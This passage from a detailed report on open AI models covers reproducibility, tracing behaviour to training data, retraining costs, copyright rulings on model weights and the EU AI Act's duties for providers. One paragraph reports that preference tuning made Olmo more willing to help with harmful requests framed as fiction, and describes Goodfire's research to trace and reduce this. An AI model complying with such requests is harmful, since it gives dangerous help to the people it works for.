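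Some tests also depend on a closed model. AlpacaEval 2, which Ettinger and colleagues used to evaluate chat, uses a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge which of two answers is better. Researchers can download Olmo and the test questions, but once OpenAI withdraws that version of GPT-4, they can no longer repeat the test exactly.

### Retraining to similar performance

Two runs of the same code on the same data will normally produce different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters using Pythia, a set of fully open models from 2023. The team retrained five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine new random seeds each. This made 50 training runs including the originals, and the team released about 7,000 new checkpoints.

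The models mostly learned at similar speeds and ended with similar abilities, whatever the seed, though training became unstable in a few outlier runs. This is encouraging for anyone trying to reproduce similar performance, at least with small models. The results also suggest a way to judge whether a reconstruction is close enough to the original, which the OSAID does not provide. One could train the original recipe with several seeds and check whether the reconstructed model's scores fall within the resulting range, though few people could afford to do this for a large model.

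Developers can also predict a large model's performance from much smaller ones trained with the same recipe. Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024 and which now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena, publishes its plans, code, data recipe and training logs as the work happens. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the team publicly predicted the loss (the average prediction error) of a model with 129 billion weights before training it, and that the result was within 1% of the prediction. Other teams that use such a predictable recipe should get similar results.

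Marin's first goal was to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public but whose training data is not. According to Hall, Marin 8B equalled or beat Llama on 16 of 19 tests. Ettinger and colleagues later tested both models themselves, and Marin led in four of five groups of tests. On coding, the two models' averages were almost equal, at 21.4% for Marin and 21.2% for Llama, but their scores on individual tests differed widely, as with Comma and the first Llama. Llama led on HumanEval by 40.4% to 31.6%, while Marin led on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, by 36.5% to 12.1%. Part of the MBPP gap may again come from the test software.

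### Rebuilding a model from its description

OpenCLIP is one of the closest attempts to rebuild a partly closed model. Tan and colleagues list it among the open versions of closed models built with public computing. The original, CLIP, is a 2021 OpenAI model that matches images with captions. OpenAI released the weights, inference code and a detailed paper, but not the training code or the 400 million captioned images it had collected. The non-profit LAION gathered 400 million captioned images of its own, and volunteers and researchers wrote new training code.

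OpenCLIP's copy of one of the smaller CLIP models scored 63.0% on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, against 63.2% for OpenAI's original. The largest OpenCLIP model trained on the same dataset fell further short, scoring 72.8% against about 75.5%. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, compared how the two families improve with more training. OpenAI's models gained more at recognising objects, and OpenCLIP's gained more at finding the right image for a caption. The architectures were the same and the training methods similar, so the researchers attribute the difference to the data.

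OpenCLIP also relied on more than a written description. LAION used OpenAI's released CLIP weights to keep only the images whose captions matched them well enough. Without those weights, LAION would have needed another filter, and the copy might have been less close to the original.

Tan and colleagues describe BLOOM, a language model from 2022, as an attempt to replicate OpenAI's GPT models on a French public supercomputer. Its developers chose their own multilingual training text, so BLOOM was unlikely to behave like GPT-3, even though the two models are almost the same size.

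### Retraining to identical weights

Reproducing identical weights would prove that the developer trained the model on exactly the published data. Similar performance cannot prove this, because leaving out a small dataset might barely change the scores.

Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference. Thinking Machines Lab found no operations in ordinary inference whose result depends on timing, but training commonly includes one such operation, in the step that calculates corrections to the attention calculation. One widely used alternative avoids the problem but requires 40% more arithmetic in that step. PyTorch, the most common training library, has a setting that is meant to force repeatable results, but Yuan and colleagues say that results can vary even with it on.

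The people running a training job also change it along the way. In its 8-billion-weight run, Marin raised the tokens per step from about 4 million to 12 million and then 16 million, which was not in the original plan. The 32-billion-weight run moved between different sets of borrowed chips. According to Marin's account of the run, the team had three groups of chips for a while, so it cut the batch from 8,192 texts to 7,680, which is divisible by three. The loss also kept jumping, and the team eventually changed the architecture mid-run to stabilise it.

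To get the same weights, someone would have to make all the same changes at the same steps, and probably use the same two generations of Google chips. The records make this possible in principle. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes restarts that continue exactly where the run stopped, and logs of the settings, code versions and datasets. Its claim that "anyone can retrace or reproduce the training" is more plausible for retracing, because reproducing the training would take a comparable supply of chips.

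Better planning reduces the improvisation but does not end it. Marin's latest model, with 535 billion weights, finished pretraining on 5 November 2026. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) marks five changes on the graph of the model's training loss. One introduced a new way of passing data between chips, two altered the mix of training data, and two lengthened the training texts.

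An outsider can check a training run with less compute by repeating only a small part of it. With full training states like those Oba and colleagues released, the outsider can start from one checkpoint, train to the next and compare the resulting weights with the released ones. Rounding would probably still cause small differences, so the outsider would first need to know how large these normally are.

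### Tracing behaviour to training data

Most researchers who use fully open models use the data and checkpoints to find out where a behaviour came from, and never retrain the models from scratch.

The quickest method is to search the training text. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds passages in an Olmo model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data, which is about 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest Olmo 2 model. It uses an alphabetical index of the text to find phrases without reading the whole collection. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows the documents they come from within a few seconds.

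A match between a model's output and a training document shows only that the model could have learned the phrase from that document. The same fact may appear in thousands of other documents in different words. To find out which data caused the output, researchers have to estimate or test how the model would change if it were trained on different data.

A team at Georgia Tech used Olmo to look for the training text that shaped the model's social reasoning. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that dialogue-heavy writing about relationships had an unusually large influence on it.

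Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, went further and changed the data used in the stage where Olmo learns from pairs of better and worse answers. According to Ai2, this stage improved the model's general abilities but also made it more willing to help with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. It then tried targeted changes to the data and measured whether they reduced the problem while keeping the other improvements.

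Goodfire's method also predicted changes that nobody had thought to test for. For example, Olmo became more likely to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. That change is harmless, but a developer would want to know about an equally unexpected one that was dangerous.

### Test questions in the training data

Open data also lets researchers check whether a model was trained on the answers to a test. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin team searched 152 open datasets, containing 25.25 trillion tokens, for any run of 13 words that also appears in a test. The team removed every document with a match, which took out 13.66 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of the original collection.

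The method is simple and easy to repeat, but it misses reworded or translated questions. It can also remove harmless documents that happen to quote the same source as a test. Because Marin publishes its list of sources and its processing code, a sceptic can apply a stricter rule and see what else it finds.

Ettinger and colleagues point out that much research on reinforcement learning starts from open-weight models whose training data is secret, so researchers cannot check whether it contains the test questions. In some experiments, meaningless rewards improved a model's scores as much as correct ones. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test during training, so almost any further training would help it recall the answers. To rule this out, the Olmo team released a set of reinforcement learning problems after removing anything that overlapped with the earlier training data.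 It also set aside four tests and ran them on Olmo 3 only after releasing the model, so that it could not tune the model to them.

### What retraining costs

The table gives the approximate cost of several training runs. Ettinger and colleagues assume a price of $2 an hour for each H100 chip. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five small, fully open models that came out on 30 November 2026. The Olmicro figures are rough estimates because they cover only pretraining and assume $5 an hour for each of the newer B300 chips.

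| Training run | Chips and time | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro, 275 million weights | 8 B300s, one day | 190 | $1,000 |
| Olmicro, 2.7 billion weights | 128 B300s, one week | 21,500 | $108,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B, one midtraining run | 512 H100s, up to 1.5 days | 18,400 | $37,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B, all stages | Up to 1,024 H100s, 56 days | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |

A university department could afford the smallest Olmicro and perhaps the largest. Olmo 3 would take a major grant. Marin's 535-billion-weight model uses 23 billion weights for each token and trained on 18 trillion tokens. This takes over twice as much arithmetic as pretraining Olmo 3 32B and would cost about $5 million at Olmo's rate. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation paid for the chips, and earlier Marin models ran on chips that Google donated. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model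 training run launched* (2026) says that most academic and non-profit groups, and even most companies, cannot do work on this scale.

These figures leave out the experiments that led to each recipe. Marin did just over 1,000 small training runs only to choose its data mix. A team that repeats a published recipe doesn't have to pay for those experiments, which may be the largest saving a full release offers.

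Checkpoints save money too. The third row of the table shows the cost of Olmo's midtraining, a short stage after the main pretraining in which the model is trained on 100 billion tokens of selected text. A researcher who wants to test different text at this stage can start from the released checkpoint and spend about a seventy-fifth of the full cost. The developer who wants to remove all Reddit posts has to pay the full cost, because those posts affected the model from the start. Olmicro's 1,707 checkpoints allow the same kind of experiment at sizes that far more people can afford, and Ai2 found that the scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points.

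Besides money, scattered documentation and scarce data can be obstacles to reproducing a model. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) says that everything needed to reproduce Snowball, a Marin model with 67 billion weights, is public "on GitHub and Discord". Piecing together a recipe from old conversations on Discord, a chat service, could take weeks. Feuer also says that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public. Snowball performs about as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which puts it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size.

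### Speech synthesis, where retraining is cheap

A single GPU is enough to train a speech synthesis model on the LJSpeech dataset, so cost is hardly an obstacle. Many researchers have trained such models, but their results are still difficult to compare.

When Ito rebuilt Google's Tacotron from its paper, he had to use LJSpeech because Google had trained the original on private recordings of another speaker. He wrote in the project's README that the quality was not yet as good as Google's demo. He could not tell how much of the gap came from his code rather than the different recordings.

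Sharing a corpus removes that uncertainty but leaves others. The LJSpeech corpus has no official division into training and test clips, so researchers make their own. In *FastSpeech 2*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2020) trained on 12,228 clips and took 523 test clips from two sections of the recordings that they had kept out of training. Kim, Kong and Son (2021) trained their model, VITS, on 12,500 clips and chose 500 test clips at random. A random test clip may come from the same chapter as hundreds of training clips, which probably makes the test easier.

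Many systems also have two parts. The first turns text into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. The second, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound. Researchers often publish a new first part and use someone else's vocoder. In both papers, listeners rated how natural Tacotron 2, a successor to Tacotron, sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating is called the mean opinion score.

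| What listeners heard | Ren and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson's real recordings | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| Tacotron 2 with a standard vocoder | 3.70 (Parallel WaveGAN) | 3.77 (HiFi-GAN) |
| Tacotron 2 with an adapted vocoder | Not tested | 4.25 (HiFi-GAN) |
| The paper's own new model | 3.83 | 4.43 |

In Kim and colleagues' test, training the vocoder further on Tacotron 2's own spectrograms raised the score by 0.48 without any change to Tacotron 2. That is more than the gap between most competing models. A score for "Tacotron 2 on LJSpeech" is therefore weak evidence about Tacotron 2 unless the paper names the vocoder.

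The scores in the two columns are not comparable. Even the scores for the real recordings, which involve no model or vocoder, differ by 0.16. Anyone who compared the columns directly would conclude that VITS, at 4.43, sounds more natural than Johnson's own recordings, which the other group of listeners rated at 4.30.

Listeners judge each clip partly against the others in the same test. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) ran a series of tests, dropping more of the weaker systems each time. Listeners still tended to use the whole scale, so a system's score depended on what else was in the test.

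The choice of listeners and instructions also matters. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS More Rigorously*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) had people rate three well-known text-to-speech systems under different conditions and got at least three different rankings, so even a single study's ranking may not hold under other conditions. Many of the 80 papers they reviewed from a 2022 speech conference left out details such as how the researchers recruited and instructed listeners.

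Better reporting would help, but playing clips from the old and new systems to the same listeners in one test is more reliable. In speech research, open weights are most useful for this kind of test, because anyone with the weights of both the model and its vocoder can generate new clips of the same sentences and repeat the comparison. Microsoft never released VALL-E's weights, so other researchers can compare their systems only with the samples it chose to publish or with their own attempts to rebuild the model.

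## Copyright claims over training data and whom they reach

Open weights let researchers repeat one another's experiments and let copyright owners look for their own books and songs in a model. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging copyright infringement involving generative AI. Most of them challenge developers for copying works to train their models. Someone who reuses a model did none of that copying, so their risk depends on which later acts also infringe copyright.

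### Four acts and who performs them

Copyright gives an owner control over particular acts, especially copying a work and distributing copies. For an AI model, the relevant acts are copying works to train it, copying or distributing the weights, running it, and publishing its outputs. A court can find one of these lawful and another unlawful.

In the table, the fine-tuner trains a model further and publishes the result, the host runs the model on its own servers for paying customers, and the application builder sells a product that sends prompts to a host.

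| Act | Fine-tuner | Host | Application builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying works to train | Only the new fine-tuning data | No | No |
| Copying or distributing weights | Both | Copies them; distributes them if it offers downloads | Neither, unless the product contains the weights |
| Running the model | For tests | Yes | Through the host |
| Publishing outputs | Rarely | Sends them to customers | Yes |

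None of the three repeats the original training, so a copyright claim over that training affects them only indirectly, for instance if the developer loses in court and stops supporting the model. A fine-tuner who adds pirated novels is in a worse position because they have copied those novels themselves.

Publishing a model's outputs carries much the same copyright risk whether the model is open or closed. If a product prints a page from a novel, its seller has probably copied that page.

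Anyone who fine-tunes or hosts an open model makes a complete copy of its weights, whereas a ChatGPT customer never receives the model's weights. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, everyone who downloads the model also copies the novel, and running the model may copy it again into the computer's memory.

### Whether weights can contain a copy

The one-weight model, y = 2.036x, doesn't contain the three measurements behind it, because countless other sets of measurements would give the same weight. But the three-weight model y = 0.8 + 1.05x + 0.25x² fits them exactly, giving 2.1, 3.9 and 6.2 for x = 1, 2 and 3. Anyone with that formula can recover all three measurements, even though none of them appears among its weights.

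A large language model keeps only general patterns from most of its training text, but it stores some passages well enough to reproduce them nearly word for word. Researchers call this storage "memorisation" and the recovery of the passages "extraction".

US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. A compressed file clearly qualifies. A language model is harder to classify because it picks tokens partly at random, and might produce a given page once in two attempts or once in a billion. Lemley and Cooper find little help on this question in the statute or earlier cases. They expect US courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward.

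They call that outcome unsatisfying as policy. One awkward result is that a better prompting technique, discovered years later, could turn a model that everyone thought was free of copies into one that contains them, with no change to its weights.

Some early plaintiffs argued that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, regardless of what it can reproduce. US courts have generally rejected this argument. That matters to reusers because, if the argument were right, nearly every model in this field would infringe.

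### The Munich and London rulings

Two European courts considered the weights themselves in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, the German collecting society for music, had sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine German songwriters. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the chatbot reproduced the lyrics when simply asked for the text or refrain of a named song, and that the court thought they were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence.

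The court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the particular data inside the model that held the lyrics. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the judges considered it irrelevant that the model stores works as probabilities and not as a plain copy. They seem right on that point, because an MP3 file doesn't hold a plain copy of a sound wave either, but a player can turn it back into the song.

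OpenAI also relied on the EU exception for text and data mining, which permits copying lawfully accessible works to analyse them automatically. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court applied the exception to assembling the training data but not to training the model. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court reasoned that memorised lyrics remain in the model as copies and serve no continuing analysis.

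The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement, provide information and pay damages, but dismissed a separate claim about misattributed lyrics (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the judges held the operator, not the user who typed the prompt, primarily responsible, and that the ruling was not yet final.

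OpenAI was the developer, host and publisher. A company that runs an open model is its operator even if it had nothing to do with training, so the Munich reasoning could apply to it. The order also bars OpenAI from storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. It binds only OpenAI, but another host with servers there would have reason to worry about a similar claim.

The London case involved Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights. Getty Images, a photo agency, dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the United Kingdom. That left the claim of secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies that someone else made. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, describes the issue as whether Stability infringed by importing the model into the UK and distributing it there. A British site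 that offers open weights for download distributes a model in much the same way.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an intangible thing such as a model can be an "article" under the statute, but that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's photographs. Getty had mainly argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, whether or not it stored the photographs.

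The Munich and London rulings may differ less in law than in outcome, although Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* calls the contrast between them sharp. The Munich court had evidence that a model produced lyrics on request, while the London judge found that Stability AI's model stored no photographs. According to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*, a developer could still infringe in the UK by supplying a model that stores protected works. An English claimant with evidence as good as GEMA's might therefore win.

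That claimant would also have to prove that the distributor knew, or had reason to believe, that the model was an infringing copy. A host that copied such weights onto a British server might be liable for the copying itself, even if it didn't know the weights were infringing.

In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", as Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports. She said the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software generally (Tobitt, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy in the UK even if it stores no copies of the works, and sites that distribute open weights would face far more claims.

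### How much of a book is in the weights

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used 200 books to measure memorisation in 14 open-weight models. They moved a 100-token window along each book and calculated the probability that a model given the window's first 50 tokens would continue with exactly the next 50.

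Researchers could calculate the chance of a model reproducing a 50-token passage without generating any text, by multiplying the model's probabilities for the correct tokens. The chance is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) if each correct token has a probability of 99%, but only about 0.5% if each has a probability of 90%. An even chance requires an average of 98.6% per token, which is very unlikely unless the model was trained on that text, usually many times.

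Most of the models did not memorise most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In the first version of the study, it had at least an even chance of reproducing each of the 50-token passages covering about 42% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The figure for a Llama model of similar size from 2023 was 4.4%. For Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13%.

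In a later version of their paper, Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly the whole Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with just its first few words and using a fixed procedure to choose the most likely continuation. This answers the objection that nobody can type 50 tokens of a book into a model without already having the book.

By Lemley and Cooper's test, Llama 3.1 70B very probably contains a copy of that book, and so everyone who has downloaded the model has a copy too. Lemley and Cooper worked on both the study and the legal article, so the article is not an independent check on how much the measurements matter. But the finding hardly helps Meta, which Lemley had previously represented in the lawsuit over Llama.

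Finding one book in a model is weak evidence that the model contains another, and so is failing to find one weak evidence that it doesn't. A host that wants to know whether its model contains a particular novel therefore has to test that novel. It can do so with any open-weight model, even if the developer has disclosed nothing about the training data.

### Fair use in the United States

US law permits some unlicensed copying as fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

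In Kadrey v Meta, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use, but only because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He stressed that other authors with better evidence might win. He also accepted that Llama could reproduce no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

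That finding is consistent with the 0.13% measured for *Sandman Slim*. It would be much harder for a court to make about *Harry Potter*, whose author was not a plaintiff. A company that hosts Llama can cite the ruling as persuasive authority, but the ruling doesn't bind other authors. It also concerned Meta's copying for training, not the copies of the weights that hosts and fine-tuners make.

Two days before the Kadrey ruling, Judge William Alsup decided Bartz v Anthropic, a similar suit by authors over the Claude models. He held that training on books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping millions of pirated books in a permanent library was not. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies, and Anthropic ran filtering software between the model and its users to prevent such copies from reaching them. Someone who downloads only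 the weights does not get that filter and would have to add one.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026. It released claims over Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025, and only for books on an agreed list. It did not release claims over outputs or grant a licence for future training. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

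Claude's weights are not public, so few people who reuse models have a direct interest in that settlement. It matters more as an indication of what similar claims could cost other developers. The settlement did not release other developers that used the same pirate libraries, or anyone who builds on their models, from such claims.

The Third Circuit issued the first US appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use on 29 September 2026. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had sued Ross Intelligence for training a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a case. The court, whose rulings bind federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld Thomson Reuters's victory. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for treating the headnotes as copyrightable.

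Mills reads the decision as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Such a rule would threaten most large language models, since publishers now sell licences for AI training. Madigan (2026), writing for a group of rights holders in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, also expects the reasoning to extend to other cases.

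A narrower reading seems better. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" and that Ross had trained a competing research platform. *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists further differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's tool did not generate text, and the headnotes involved relatively little creativity.

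Even on the narrow reading, the ruling suggests a legal risk for fine-tuners. A start-up that fine-tunes an open model on a competitor's articles to sell a rival product resembles Ross more closely than Meta does. The start-up would still face the claim even if the base model had been trained only on licensed data.

### The EU's pending case

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher claims that Google trained Gemini on its news articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, points out that the claim rests on press publishers' special right over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

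On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union to decline to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing shows that Google trained on this publisher's articles. He added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training anyway. The Court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) summarises his opinion.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes two limits on that permission. A developer may not take works from obviously illegal sources or break through technical barriers, and must respect an owner's machine-readable opt-out. A reuser therefore faces much less legal risk with a model trained on pages from sites that had not opted out than with one trained on a pirate library.

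If the Court of Justice agrees with Szpunar (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026), the Munich court's view that the exception stops before training will be difficult to defend. A German court might still hold that lyrics which remain in a finished model are a separate copy outside the exception. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have only begun their deliberations, and Szpunar warns that some of his views on the training questions are provisional.

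Szpunar gives firmer advice about chatbots that retrieve articles from the web while they answer. He says a provider can infringe publishers' rights if the chatbot gets around a paywall, or if its answer copies an article's wording so closely that users no longer need the original. The chatbot may still repeat the article's facts. The publisher gave only one example, Gemini's summary of an article about a singer who hoped to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The summary included an invented detail, a pool 25 metres long. Rijo reports that, in Szpunar's view, the summary did not appear to infringe.

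Under this proposal, a provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. An application builder who connects an open model to web search would probably count as a provider. Openly licensed training data would not protect the builder, because the application retrieves the articles after training.

### Does open data lower the risk?

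Supporters of open data say it lowers a reuser's risk because the reuser can check it. This is true of one kind of check, a search for a particular work. Someone who uses Olmo 3 can search its training text for a novel, for example. If neither the novel nor any long quotation from it is there, the model cannot have learned the novel's wording in training, and any resemblance in its output is a coincidence, which copyright does not forbid.

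Finding a copyrighted novel in the training data doesn't change the legal status of the weights, and it may increase the reuser's liability. In the UK, a distributor who has seen the novel in the dataset might have reason to believe that the model is an infringing copy. In the US, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Courts can also treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, so refusing to look isn't safe.

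No reuser can check permission for every page in a web dataset. Checking works far better for openly licensed data, but it still catches only some mistakes. For example, a pirated book uploaded under a false Creative Commons notice looks much like a book licensed by its copyright holder.

A better reason to value open data is that a host can index the training text and block any output that matches a long passage from it. OLMoTrace already finds such matches within seconds. If the data is undisclosed, a host can block only outputs that match works it knows about and has obtained itself.

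Developers worry that open data increases their risk, because claimants can search it too. Meta's experience supports this. Its 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model listed Books3, the collection of pirated books, among the training data, and book authors cited the paper when they sued Meta. Meta disclosed far less about its later models. By contrast, the publisher Like Company could not show that Google had trained on its articles, and Szpunar treated the training questions as hypothetical.

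Keeping training data secret only partly protects a developer from copyright claims. A US court can order a defendant to hand over records of its training data, and the evidence of Anthropic's pirated library came out in litigation. If the weights are open, an author can also run the extraction test without the dataset. Still, an author who doesn't know whether a model was trained on their book is less likely to start an expensive lawsuit.

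Publishing a dataset adds a fifth act to the four above, because the developer is then distributing the works themselves. A fair use argument based on training doesn't obviously cover distribution. The EU mining exception doesn't obviously cover it either, since it permits reproducing works but not making them available to the public.

Both claims are therefore largely right for web data. The developer takes on the added risk while reusers get much of the benefit, which may help explain why so few developers publish such datasets. With openly licensed data, the developer's worry mostly disappears, because a claimant who searches the data will usually find a licence.

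### Indemnities and "as is" terms

In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to indemnify business customers, meaning to cover their legal costs and damages, against copyright claims over the output of certain paid AI services. Google's indemnity also covered claims over its training data.

These indemnities have conditions. Microsoft required customers to keep its content filters on to be covered. Providers also commonly exclude customers who set out to produce infringing text, and claims that arise from data the customer supplied for fine-tuning. An indemnity covers the costs of a lawsuit, but it doesn't keep a product running if a court orders the provider to withdraw the model.

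Open models normally come with no promise to protect users against infringement claims. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences provide the work "as is" and disclaim any warranty that it doesn't infringe other people's rights, and OpenMDW makes recipients responsible for clearing those rights. Meta's Llama 4 licence also requires users to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their own use or distribution of the model. A company sued over its Llama product might therefore have to pay Meta's legal costs as well as its own.

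Apache 2.0 lets anyone who redistributes a work sell their own warranty or indemnity for it. IBM publishes its Granite models under Apache 2.0 and has offered an indemnity to customers who use them through its paid platform. A cloud company's indemnity often covers only its own models, so a reuser who rents an open model from that company may not be covered.

### Three reusers

Suppose three companies each sell a writing assistant that runs on their own servers in Germany, with customers in Europe and the United States. One uses gpt-oss-120b, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed. Another uses Olmo 3, trained largely on disclosed web pages, and the third uses Comma, trained on the openly licensed Common Pile. A novelist writes to all three companies, says their models were trained on her book without permission, and asks them to stop using the models.

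| | gpt-oss-120b | Olmo 3 | Comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company search the training data for the novel? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it test whether the model reproduces the novel? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If the novel was in the data, was there a licence? | Unknown | Probably not | There should be one, but it may be false |
| Can it filter outputs against the training text? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who pays for a lawsuit? | The company | The company | The company |

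The company with gpt-oss-120b can buy the novel and run the 50-token test on it. If the model reproduces long passages, it was almost certainly trained on them, and under the Munich court's reasoning the company's German servers hold an unlawful copy. If the test finds nothing, the company can tell the novelist that her book doesn't seem to be in the weights, but not whether OpenAI trained on it.

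The company with Olmo 3 can search the training data for the book, which may settle the matter in an afternoon. Suppose it finds a chapter copied from a fan's website, and the model has a 0.1% chance of reproducing one passage when a prompt leads up to it. If customers send 5,000 such prompts a year, the company should expect about five outputs containing the passage, which a filter would stop. The novelist could still object to the weights, but a 0.1% chance is weak evidence under Lemley and Cooper's test that they contain a copy. She would have a much stronger case if the model produced the chapter on request.

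The company using Comma will most likely find nothing, because a commercial novel should not be in the Common Pile. If someone uploaded the book under a false licence, the company has the same problem as the Olmo user, but better evidence that it acted in good faith. It also runs a small risk of breaching the CC BY licence, which covers much of the Common Pile, if an output repeats a long passage without credit.

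The novelist would probably sue a developer before any of these three companies. Developers carried out the training and usually have more money than their users, and every defendant in the rulings above had developed the model or tool in dispute. The companies' risk would grow if higher courts adopted the Munich view of weights, particularly for models that reproduce well-known books.

Comma is the safest of the three on copyright, but it performs like a model from 2023, which may be too weak for a writing assistant. A company that needs something stronger could choose Olmo 3, investigate complaints itself and pay its own lawyers. Or it could buy a closed service with an indemnity. The provider would then pay for most claims, but the company could check very little.

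## Regulatory duties of those who modify or deploy open models

Regulatory duties can begin as soon as someone offers a model to the public, whereas a reuser owes a copyright owner nothing until the owner brings a claim. The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, on the "provider". The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, confirms that the Act covers providers based outside the EU.

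The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these rules. They do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. If a developer uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face, the guidelines treat the developer, not the site, as the provider.

### What the open-source exemption waives

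The EU AI Act exempts some open-source models from some of its rules. A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models.

| Duty of the provider | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
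| A representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission explains that the copyright policy and the summary are still required because an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data a developer used or whether the developer respected copyright. The policy must include a way to identify and obey copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining.

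The exemption helps developers but leaves companies that build on their models somewhat worse off. A company that builds on a closed model is entitled to documentation of the model's capabilities, limitations and training data. With an exempt model, it has to rely on what the developer chose to publish, although it can test the weights itself.

The summary will fill little of that gap. Under the Commission's template, published in July 2025, providers name large public datasets and, for scraped text, the domains that supplied the most content. A reuser of gpt-oss-120b may learn more from this than OpenAI has otherwise disclosed, but nobody could rebuild a dataset from it.

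### The licence test and the OSAID

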